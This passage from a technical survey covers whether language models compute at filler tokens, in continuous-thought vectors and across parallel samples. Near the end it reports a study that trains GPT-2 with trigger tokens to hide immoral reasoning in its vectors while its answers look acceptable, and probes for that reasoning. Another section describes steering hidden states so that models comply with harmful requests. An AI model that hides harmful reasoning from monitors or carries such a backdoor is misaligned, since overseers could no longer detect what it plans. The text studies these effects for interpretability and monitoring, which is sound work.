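A number can be readable at a dot without the model using it there. To test whether the model does use it, Brauer and colleagues copied the contents of the dots from one question to another. Suppose one prompt asks for silicon's atomic number plus 62 (14 + 62 = 76) and another asks for iron's plus 62 (26 + 62 = 88). They run both prompts, then replace the keys and values at the filler positions in every layer of the silicon prompt's KV cache with those from the iron prompt. The model then answers with the silicon question still in place.

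With 100 dots, across 500 pairs of questions, this transplant moved the answer to the question that supplied the dots (88 in the example) from about rank 96 among possible next tokens to about rank 11. In 13 per cent of cases the model gave that answer. If the dots helped only by making the prompt longer, the transplant should have changed nothing, because both prompts have the same dots in the same places.

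This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the filler entries. It also shows that the dots aren't merely attention sinks, since swapping entries that held no information about the question wouldn't favour the other question's answer.

The transplant also works for numbers that the model has to compute. For the systems of equations, the researchers used 409 pairs of prompts that ended with the same arithmetic but had different values for the variable in the question, such as 79 and 85. The transplant moved the other prompt's answer from about rank 236 to rank 15. The model changed its answer in 34.7 per cent of cases but switched to the other prompt's answer in only 6.4 per cent, so about four in five of the changed answers were some third number.

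This is probably because a transplant replaces only part of what the model reads. The answer position can still attend to the original question, so it gets conflicting information from the question and the dots, and the result may fit neither prompt. The one-fact results are consistent with this, since outright swaps rose from 13 to 22 per cent when the model had originally been right on the prompt that supplied the dots and wrong on the other. In those cases, the original calculation probably competed less with the transplanted one.

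The two-fact questions allow a finer test, because the lens finds the two facts at different positions. The researchers paired questions that shared one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon, and used 50 dots. The filler region had 53 positions, presumably because it included the label. They then transplanted either the whole region, only the positions where the lens could read the differing fact in more than 15 per cent of questions, or only the rest:

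| Differing fact | Positions replaced | Rise in rank of the other answer | Outright swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens reads it | 65 places | 4.4% |
| First | the other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens reads it | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

For the first fact, 12 positions had almost as much effect as all 53, while the other 41 had very little. The lens therefore seems to find positions that the model uses. At least 25 of the 53 positions carried neither fact clearly enough to pass the threshold, so even when filler helps, the number of tokens is a poor guide to how many contribute.

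Padding can also carry information in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. These models pad short answers with end-of-sequence tokens. In *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, Breckner and Schuster (2026) paired prompts that described the same boxes of objects but asked about different boxes. When they swapped the padding's hidden states between the two prompts, the model often gave the contents of the box the other prompt asked about. Padding can help even though it comes after the answer, because attention in these models runs in both directions.

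### A gain that needs no information from the question

Filler can also improve accuracy when the hidden states at its positions contain no work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplications without solved examples and prevented the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. The hidden states at those positions then couldn't depend on the numbers to be multiplied, yet the model still did better than without filler. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens may help by redistributing attention or by changing the positions of later tokens.

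Another task, counting the variables in a piece of code, gave results closer to those from DeepSeek V3. A list of animal names helped a lot, while a list of Fibonacci numbers helped little. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state across the filler. From layer 15 of the model's 94 onwards, the probe was more accurate with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers or no filler.

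They also copied hidden states from runs with animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them in layers 0 to 30 closed more than 90 per cent of the accuracy gap between the two fillers. This is weaker evidence than the transplants between questions, because hidden states in the earliest layers mostly represent the tokens themselves, and copying them is close to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that early hidden states may steer later computation without containing any intermediate results.

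A gain in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model computes something at the filler tokens, but the transplants provide the further evidence needed for DeepSeek V3's additions and equations.

### Decoding the dots without knowing the answer

In the lens tests, the researchers already knew which numbers to look for. Someone auditing a model usually wouldn't, so Brauer and colleagues also built a decoder that needs no training and no correct answers. It has four stages:

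1. The software records the hidden state at every layer and filler position.
2. It applies the logit lens to the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, it subtracts the average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions. This removes tokens that appear everywhere, such as formatting words.
3. It adds up each token's remaining scores over all these layers and positions, and keeps the 50 highest.
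4. A second language model, the judge, receives this list and guesses which numbers or concepts the first model was using. It doesn't get the question or the model's answer.

In one published list, the top ten tokens include the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". The question was almost certainly about boron and neptunium, elements 5 and 93. Their atomic numbers add up to 98, which is californium's, so the list seems to contain the result as well.

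The table shows how often the decoder recovered the intermediate values when the model had answered correctly. Without a judge, a value counted as recovered only if it was among the two highest-scoring tokens of the relevant kind. With the judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6), it had to be among the first two guesses. For two-fact addition, both facts had to meet this criterion.

| Task and model | Without a judge | With the judge |
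|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter questions, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter questions, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

A capable judge might guess likely answers instead of reading them from the list. The researchers checked this by giving it lists from other questions, and its accuracy fell to around 1 per cent. For two-fact addition, they also tested which parts of the correct lists the judge used. When they removed everything except numbers, its accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3 to 36.4 per cent, about the same as without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, its accuracy fell to 39.2 per cent on DeepSeek V3 and 28.2 per cent on Kimi K2.

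The judge therefore mostly uses the element names to pick the right numbers from the list. It can also work out some numbers itself, since anyone who knows the periodic table can get 5 and 93 from "boron" and "Np". That still depends on information from the hidden states, but the judge's score overstates how often the numbers themselves are easy to read. In the equations, where the variable names are meaningless, the judge added almost nothing. The prompt also helped the judge somewhat, because it described the tokens as coming from a calculation and requested two numbers.

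### Filler compared with written reasoning

Brauer and colleagues also used the equations to compare filler with a chain of thought. They mapped where the values in each chain of steps (50, 100, 79, 158 and 129 in the example with bec and cad) became readable in DeepSeek V3. They used 500 questions per condition, with no filler, 25 dots or written steps.

Without filler, the values appear at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, they keep this layer order but spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. Computation with filler therefore looks more like an ordinary single pass spread over many positions than like an unwritten chain of thought. This comparison rests on averages for one task, and the researchers don't claim it proves that filler and written reasoning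 use different algorithms.

The pattern fits the theory that filler adds room for parallel work but no serial depth. Looking up tungsten doesn't depend on looking up carbon, so the model can do both in the same layers at different positions. The sum needs both results and is most readable eight or nine layers higher. The steps of the equations do depend on each other, so the extra positions may instead give the model more chances to complete a calculation that already fits in one pass.

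The decoder's results also help explain how the dots improve accuracy on these questions. The value of the queried variable, 79 in the example, was among the decoder's top two numbers at the filler positions for 82 per cent of the correct answers. The next product, 158, was among them for 61 per cent, and the final answer for 22 per cent. The model therefore does some of the arithmetic at the dots, rather than only collecting the definitions there. But we can't tell from these figures whether it computes 79 at a few dots and uses it at the end, or attempts the whole calculation at many dots and combines the results. Transplanting hidden states only from the positions where 79 is readable, and separately from those where 129 is, could help settle this.

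### What these methods can miss

All four tasks have intermediate results with short names, such as a number, a city or an element, but a plan, an intention or a set of probabilities may have no single token that the lens could show. The Jacobian lens also works mainly with single tokens. Neither lens shows information that hidden states represent in ways unrelated to the vocabulary, or the computation in the attention patterns.

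Researchers can train a probe to detect such information, but they need examples for which they already know the correct value. Kim and colleagues used probes on a small Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned with pause tokens between reasoning steps. From the full stop just before each pause, they could read the result of the current step 28 per cent of the time, about twice as often as in a model fine-tuned without pauses. In models trained with pauses, some of the relevant information may therefore be at neighbouring tokens, and a decoder that reads only the pause tokens would miss it.

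The tests on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 included no incentive to conceal computation. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their decoder would work on a model trained to make its hidden states look harmless. The decoder also requires access to the hidden states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or Gemini, even though filler improves some of these models' answers.

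## Tests of whether continuous thoughts do the reasoning

Coconut and CODI replace written reasoning steps with vectors, but the vectors may not carry those steps. Training also changes the model's parameters, and the changed model might answer just as well from the question alone, or from some regularity in the data that reveals the answer. Hao and colleagues' own results raise this doubt, because GPT-2 did almost as well on the ProsQA logic puzzles when nothing replaced the removed steps.

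Researchers can test continuous thoughts by removing, replacing or editing them and checking whether the answer changes. They can also train control models that lack one part of the method. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), for example, gives one control the same schedule of increasingly hard problems but no continuous thoughts. If the control improves as much as the full model, the continuous thoughts can't be the cause of the improvement.

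### Search patterns without continuous thoughts

Hao and colleagues found evidence that Coconut searches several branches at once. They interrupted the model after a few continuous thoughts and looked at the probabilities it assigned to possible next concepts. With more thoughts, the probability shifted towards concepts on the correct route, as it would in a search that gradually narrows.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-2 with two controls. The first was trained through Coconut's stages with pause tokens instead of vectors, and showed the same pattern. The second used vectors, but each training example had a 30 per cent chance of coming from a different stage. In this model the pattern reversed, and probabilities for nearby concepts were high but fell at greater depth. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training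 schedule rather than from feeding vectors back.

The evidence from arithmetic has a similar problem. Shen and colleagues used the logit lens to read intermediate results from CODI's thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results even more often at the control's pause tokens, although the control scored only 26.4 per cent on GSM8K and CODI scored 41.8. The numbers at the pause tokens may still reflect real computation, as they did at DeepSeek V3's dots. But because they appear without vector feedback, finding such numbers in CODI's thoughts isn't evidence for the feedback in particular.

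### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts when the models answered. They trained a separate model for each task and repeated the test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows accuracy with and without the thoughts (or pause tokens):

| Model | ProsQA (logic) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
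| GPT-2, pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| GPT-2, Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| Llama, Coconut | 99.6% → 99.6% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Llama, CODI | 99.8% → 99.8% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Llama, pause tokens | 99.8% → 99.8% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Llama, Coconut with mixed stages | 99.8% → 99.8% | 51.7% → 49.4% |

Without the continuous thoughts, seven of the eight models did just as well on ProsQA, but Coconut and CODI lost between 16 and 28 points on GSM8K.

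However, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the vectors carried reasoning steps. The Llama model that used pause tokens instead of vectors lost 23 points when the tokens were removed. It may have done useful computation at those positions, or its accuracy may have dropped simply because it had been trained with them.

GPT-2 trained with mixed stages scored higher on arithmetic without its continuous thoughts. This may be because its training included some examples with the full written chain and no continuous thoughts. A prompt without them resembles those examples, so the model may have gone back to writing out its steps. Its score without them, 39.1 per cent, is close to the 41.9 per cent that GPT-2 scored with ordinary written reasoning.

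Another test by Aswal and colleagues avoids the problem of missing positions. Like the filler transplants in DeepSeek V3, it copies hidden states from a run on one question into a run on another question with a different answer. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts restored none of the first question's output. On GSM8K, in the GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and CODI, copying all the thoughts restored the first question's output better than copying any other group of positions. In the Llama models, copying all the thoughts worked well for CODI but hardly at all for Coconut. So at least some small models store information about an arithmetic question in their thoughts.

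They also located the part of each vector that matters most. For each thought $h$, they found the few directions in which a small change affects the prediction loss most, and called the part of the vector along those directions $h_B$. They then replaced the thought with

$$h + (\alpha - 1)\,h_B$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes that part, and a value above 1 amplifies it. On GSM8K, deleting it lowered accuracy in every GPT-2 model, while deleting the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, deleting it had no effect, but strong amplification changed some answers. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's use of its thoughts is a matter of degree. But they amplified that part by up to 100 times, and changed answers under such extreme inputs are weak evidence of how a model normally uses its thoughts.

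### Giving a model another question's thoughts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five thoughts each. They gave the models MMLU questions together with thoughts from other MMLU questions, and did the same with written chains:

| Model | Accuracy, written chain | Accuracy, Coconut | Answers changed (written / Coconut) |
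|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

A wrong written chain badly misled every model, while wrong vectors hardly affected accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's vectors are placeholders.

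There are two reasons for caution. The models had trained only on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, so they had never learned to store anything useful about an MMLU question in the vectors. Also, a written chain often states its conclusion, so swapping chains can give the model a wrong answer as well as the wrong reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models into complying with harmful requests. They trained a classifier to tell from a hidden state whether a request was harmful, then pushed the hidden states towards the "harmless" side. With Llama 3, this worked for 50 per cent of requests when they edited the written reasoning and 5 per cent when they edited the continuous thoughts. With Qwen2.5, the rates were much closer, at 11.9 and 9.6 per cent.

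### Shortcuts in the training data

If the vectors don't do the reasoning, a model may get its answers from a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data for a Coconut version of Llama 3 8B. In one test, C was the correct option for about 75 per cent of the MMLU training questions. On a balanced test set, about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30 per cent after normal training.

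Another test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Zhang and colleagues added a passage about the correct answer to each training question, without saying that it was the answer. The trained model scored nearly 100 per cent when the added passage was about the correct answer, 13 per cent without an added passage, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the added passages scored slightly above 60 per cent in all three cases.

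This shows that Coconut training doesn't protect a model from shortcuts. It doesn't show that the vectors encourage them, because the comparison has no model trained on the same biased data with written reasoning throughout. Zhang and colleagues point out that shortcut errors rose from 20 per cent after the first pass through the data, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100 per cent after the second, which introduced vectors. But a second pass over biased data would probably strengthen the shortcut even without vectors.

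### Four thoughts before a chess move

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its continuous thoughts. He trained Qwen3-14B on chess positions with written explanations in five sections, and replaced the first two sections with two continuous thoughts each. Replacing a third section reduced the share of legal moves to 19 per cent, so he went back to four thoughts, and the model still wrote out the other three sections before its move. He then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that gave any answer with an illegal move the lowest score.

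He ran the same tests on 100 positions before and after this step:

| What the four thought positions contain | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Random vectors worked as well as the model's own continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves by 10 percentage points with the thoughts and 13 without them, so the gain didn't depend on the model having the thoughts when it chose a move. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is in the weights. However, in a larger test with 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning, removing the thoughts caused a small but statistically significant drop in performance.

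The thoughts also contained little about the board. Their cosine similarity between different boards was about 0.99, both before and after reinforcement learning (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction). The four thoughts differed from each other, but the sequence was nearly the same for every board. Kshirsagar also tried the Jacobian lens, which identified the upcoming piece about 94 per cent of the time on written chess reasoning but gave mostly incoherent output at the thought positions.

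These results come from a single training run, and the model was weak at chess. It matched a chess engine's best move 9 or 10 per cent of the time, about as often as a random legal move would. The vectors may have had very little reasoning to carry, and the three written sections could have made up for anything the vectors lost.

### The same pattern with the opposite interpretation

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to switch between text and continuous thoughts on maths problems, and treats the thoughts as necessary. According to Kshirsagar, its tests used problems that the model had solved using latent steps. Replacing the thoughts with zeros reduced accuracy from 100 to 33.3 per cent, while skipping the latent steps lowered it by 19.0 points and substituting random vectors of the same length lowered it by 9.5 points.

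The result with zeros is weak evidence in both studies, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model has received and may disrupt it regardless of what the thoughts normally contain. The loss of 9.5 points is more relevant, since it suggests that the content mattered on some problems. But the test included only problems the model had solved, so any disturbance could only lower the score. The percentages would also fit a set of 21 problems, where a loss of 9.5 points would mean two more wrong answers.

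### Evidence that thoughts can be read and steered

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describing the vectors as compressed but faithful versions of the reasoning steps. They studied Coconut and CODI in two Llama models and one Qwen3 model, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Part of their evidence is that a linear map can turn a model's thoughts into good approximations of the hidden states at the corresponding steps of a written chain. They also trained a function to fall with each step from the question to the answer. It did so for 99.0 per cent of the sequences, which they take as a sign of steady progress towards a solution. However, the function might only have learned to recognise each thought's position. The chess model's thoughts would probably pass this test too, since they follow nearly the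 same sequence on every board.

Their interventions are more informative:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards a vector associated with the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Use the thoughts from another question | 2.5% |
| Use the written chain from another question | 95.0% |

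Small edits to a single early thought changed more than a fifth of the answers, so these vectors can influence the result. Chang and colleagues also used edits to improve accuracy without further training. They tried five kinds of edit on three maths benchmarks, with every combination of model and training method, and all 90 scores rose, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, scores rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points.

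The strongest support for their view comes from an edit that moves thoughts towards the hidden states of written reasoning, which raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's GSM8K score with CODI from 60.7 to 62.2 per cent. The edit guided by the correct answer is less convincing, because it uses information the model wouldn't have when answering a real question.

### Why the studies disagree

Chang and colleagues' conclusions differ from the sceptics' more than their results do. When they removed all the thoughts, nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same, and swapping thoughts between questions changed even fewer answers than it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the type of intervention. A targeted edit shows that a vector can change the answer, while a swap shows whether the model normally depends on the vector's information about the question.

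Whether continuous thoughts matter also depends on the task. Aswal and colleagues used the same training methods on both of their tasks, and the thoughts mattered for arithmetic but not for logic puzzles. In a ProsQA puzzle, the model only has to choose between two named candidates, which it may have learned to do in one pass, whereas a GSM8K answer requires several calculations in sequence. Neither Zhang and colleagues' swaps nor Kshirsagar's chess tests used arithmetic problems, so their results don't rule out that thoughts help with calculations.

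Model size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both tested 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Coconut's thoughts may still be less useful in larger models. Liu and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Coconut model produced nearly identical vectors for different questions, so swapping them would change little. CODI's thoughts seem more useful, at least in the 1-billion-parameter model that Aswal and colleagues tested.

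Individual thoughts can also differ in importance. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on arithmetic and common-sense questions. According to Aswal and colleagues' summary, the effects varied across steps and extended beyond neighbouring ones. Researchers could settle more of the disagreement by running the same swap test on one task with both methods at several model sizes.

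### Six steps with different amounts of useful work

The Coconut models based on GPT-2 use six continuous thoughts on both ProsQA and GSM8K, so their latent step counts are the same. Removing the thoughts lowered the score by 0.2 points on ProsQA and by 28 points on GSM8K. On ProsQA, the thoughts add serial depth with almost no benefit, so counting them overstates the useful work, just as counting the words of a restated question does.

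Aswal and colleagues also found that these ProsQA thoughts hardly changed from one step to the next. Copying the previous thought was the best way to predict the next one. This lack of change is hard to reconcile with a search that advances one step at a time.

A position can also help the model regardless of which vector it holds. If a model does as well with random vectors but worse if you remove the positions, the thoughts may be serving as pause tokens, with their serial depth unused. Latent step counts would be easier to interpret if researchers reported accuracy with the model's own thoughts, with thoughts from another question, and with no thoughts.

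A model's continuous thoughts may contribute to its answer even if it does equally well without them. Aswal and colleagues note that a model can have more than one way of reaching the same answer, so it may use another when the thoughts are removed. In that case the thoughts aren't needed for accuracy, but someone monitoring the model would still want to know what they contain.

### Detecting harmful reasoning in vectors

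Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a small model to reason harmfully in continuous thoughts and then tried to detect it. He started with 12,000 short stories about social situations and had GPT-4o write a moral and an immoral line of reasoning for each. He then used Coconut's staged training to teach GPT-2 to respond to two trigger tokens, which this table calls T and O:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in testing |
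|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | 12.4% |

T by itself is the important case because someone who reads only the answers would miss it. The model has learned to replace an immoral line of reasoning with vectors, but it still gives an acceptable answer.

To detect this state, Ramjee trained a linear classifier on each of the six thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only O, where the answers differ. He then tested the classifiers on prompts with only T and prompts with no trigger, where the answers look alike. The classifier for the first thought was right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell with each later thought, to 58.3 per cent for the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the harmful action early and then suppresses it, so a monitor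 should look at the early thoughts.

The classifier may simply have learned to detect a trace of the trigger token T, which could fade in later thoughts, rather than any harmful reasoning. In both training and testing, T appears in every example the classifier should flag and in no others. Ramjee's design rules out this problem for O, which appears in both groups during training, but not for T. Training several tokens to have the same effect as T, and testing the classifier on one it hadn't seen, would help distinguish the two explanations.

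It is also unclear whether the thoughts cause the immoral answers, because both triggers stay in the prompt and the model could read them when it answers. Ramjee also mixed training stages with a 30 per cent probability, the same setting that left Aswal and colleagues' models least dependent on their thoughts in arithmetic. One test would be to take the thoughts from a prompt with both triggers and insert them into a prompt with only O. If the model then gave immoral answers, the harmful decision would have to be in the thoughts.

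## Parallel sampling, voting and search

In parallel sampling, a model works on the same question many times, and software then chooses among the results or combines them. The user may see one chain of thought when the model wrote 16. If each chain has 1,000 tokens, a model with 37 billion active parameters performs about $16 \times 7.4 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, and the visible chain accounts for a sixteenth of them. Serial depth hardly changes because the chains run side by side, so the longest sequence of dependent steps is still one chain plus whatever the final choice requires.

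### Voting, scoring and tree search

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, uses only the final answers:

1. The model writes $n$ chains for the same question, drawing its tokens at random so that the chains differ.
2. The software extracts the final answer from each chain.
3. It returns the most frequent answer.

If five chains end in 42, 17, 42, 36 and 42, the software returns 42. It may show the user one of the three chains that reached 42, or none.

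Best-of-$n$ replaces the vote with a scoring model and returns the chain with the highest score. An outcome reward model gives each complete chain one score. A process reward model scores each step, and the chain's score is then, for example, the mean, the lowest or the last of the step scores.

Training a scoring model also takes many chains. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to label steps without human help. The model restarts from a given step several times, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, so a step gets 0.7 if 7 out of 10 do.

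Tree search selects among chains before they are finished. Suppose the model writes 16 possible first steps. The software scores them, keeps the best four and has the model write four continuations of each, which gives 16 candidates for the second step. After ten rounds, the model has written 160 steps, and the finished chain contains ten of them. At 100 tokens per step, the reader sees 1,000 tokens out of 16,000. Each round has to wait for the scores from the previous one, so tree search adds some serial depth. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) left such methods out of their comparisons in *Share More, Search Less* because the waiting makes them slow.

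### The chance that one attempt succeeds

If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 16$, this is 97 per cent. Coverage, or pass@$k$, is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on repeated sampling, studied how coverage grows with the number of attempts.

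When $kp$ is much smaller than 1, the formula gives roughly $kp$. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why plain sampling leaves many hard problems unsolved. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000, then 16 attempts give a 1.6 per cent chance of solving the problem, and 1,000 attempts give only 63 per cent.

The formula applies to a single question, so putting a benchmark average into it can be very misleading. A model that scores 20 per cent might have a one-in-five chance on every question, and then 16 attempts would cover 97 per cent of them. But it might instead always solve the same fifth of the questions and never solve the rest, in which case coverage stays at 20 per cent however many attempts it makes.

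Coverage is also only a ceiling. To benefit from it, the software has to find the correct attempt among the others.

### When voting finds the right answer

Voting works if the correct answer is the most common one, even without a majority. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's chains reach the correct number and the rest are spread over wrong numbers, none with more than 10 per cent. With enough chains, the vote will almost certainly be right.

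If 40 per cent of the chains make the same mistake and fewer reach the right answer, the vote will tend to settle on that mistake, and adding chains makes this more likely. When there are only two possible answers and each chain has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a vote among three chains is right 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 chains about 98 per cent. If each chain has only a 40 per cent chance, those figures fall to 35 per cent and about 2 per cent.

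### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-$n$ makes high-scoring chains more likely than in a single answer, by at most a factor of $n$. Each possible chain has a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that a random chain from the model scores lower. A single random chain is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. For the best of $n$ chains, the density at rank $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ chains can be the best and the other $n - 1$ must all score lower. This density is never more than $n$ because $u$ is at most 1.

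The usual measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each chain, and averages it over the chains that selection returns:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If some chains have equal scores, the change is smaller, so the formula gives a maximum.

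This number measures optimisation strength, or how hard the procedure pushes a model's output towards whatever the scorer rewards. It doesn't depend on the length of the chains. Choosing the best of 16 samples moves the output by at most 1.84 nats, whether the samples are ten-token answers or 10,000-token proofs. Researchers can also compute the KL divergence between a model before and after reinforcement learning, which lets them compare selection and training on the same scale.

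The limit grows slowly with the number of chains. With 1,000 chains it is 5.91 nats, about three times the limit with 16, for over 60 times the computation. Selection also can't make any particular chain more than $n$ times as likely as it was before. If one in a million of a model's chains is correct, even a perfect scorer choosing among 16 chains will find a correct one at most 16 times in a million.

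### What an imperfect scorer costs

Suppose a scorer simply accepts or rejects each chain, and the software returns one of the accepted chains at random. If the scorer accepts a share $t$ of the correct chains and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the returned chain is correct with probability

$$\frac{t p}{t p + f (1 - p)}$$

The chance that an accepted chain is correct doesn't depend on the number of chains either. With $p = 0.2$ and a scorer that accepts every correct chain and a tenth of the wrong ones, that chance is $0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08)$, or 71 per cent. With 16 chains, the scorer will nearly always have accepted at least one, so a 17th adds almost nothing to accuracy, even though coverage keeps rising towards 100 per cent. On a hard question with $p = 0.02$, an accepted chain has only a 17 per cent chance of being correct with the same scorer.

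With scorers that give graded marks, accuracy can fall rather than level off as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong chain with a very high mark, and best-of-$n$ will pick it. Where a program can check the result exactly, as with a known final answer or a complete set of software tests, $f$ is close to zero and selection can reach most of the coverage. Most questions from ordinary users have no such check. The software can also select chains without a scoring model by using signals from inside the model, such as the deep-thinking ratio.

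### Chains that repeat each other

Parallel chains often make the same discoveries and the same mistakes. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe the effect with a simplified statistical model in which each chain gives a noisy signal about the answer, and the noise in any two chains has correlation $\rho$. Then $K$ chains carry as much information as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 64 chains are worth about 8.8 independent chains and 128 are worth 9.3. The value can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 10. They don't offer this as a literal description of language models, but it shows how a large token count can include a lot of repeated work.

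They also observed the repetition directly by having Qwen3-30B-A3B work on competition problems in 64 separate branches. They counted how many findings in each stretch of text were new and how many had already appeared in another branch. As the branches got longer, new findings became rarer and duplicates more common.

Their method, Collaborative Parallel Thinking, lets the branches share what they find:

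1. Each branch writes 2,048 tokens and then pauses.
2. The same model reads the new text and extracts short notes, such as intermediate results, constraints and counterexamples.
3. The software adds these notes to a common pool, leaving out any that closely resemble a note already there.
4. In the sharing phase, it puts up to 512 notes from the pool into every branch's prompt before the branches continue.

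The branches begin without sharing, so that they explore different directions. Sharing starts when the rate of new notes falls below 40 per cent of its initial level, and stops when it falls below 10 per cent. Wang, Lin and colleagues varied the starting point with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 64 branches, on problems from the HMMT, a student mathematics tournament. The table shows the average accuracy of a single branch:

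| Sharing starts when new notes fall below | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the initial rate (immediately) | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| 60% | 56.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 65.3% |
| 40% | 58.4% | 66.8% |
| 30% | 53.9% | 59.7% |

Sharing too early probably sends all the branches in the same direction, and sharing too late leaves them little time to use the notes.

With the 40 per cent setting, the 64 branches generated about 1.57 million tokens per problem on the 2024 set, or roughly 24,500 per branch. A user who saw only one branch would see less than 2 per cent of the text.

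Wang, Lin and colleagues report that sharing gave higher accuracy than independent sampling for the same waiting time and for the same number of generated tokens. The method looked less favourable when measured in FLOPs. Each change to the notes changes the prompt, and standard software then has to process the whole branch again, so a method can generate fewer tokens and still need more computation. By the $2N$ rule, 1.57 million tokens through 4 billion parameters take about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations. The paper's estimate for the branches is $1.4 \times 10^{17}$, about eleven times as much. Attention over long texts explains part of the gap, and the repeated processing probably explains most of it.

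### Search that keeps a record

Chains can also build on earlier attempts if the software stores the results and passes them on. Lalan, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search*, used this approach to write unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. Their system looks for unusual inputs that might expose a fault. In each round:

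1. A language model proposes inputs, using the record of earlier inputs and how well they did. In the first round, fixed rules propose them instead.
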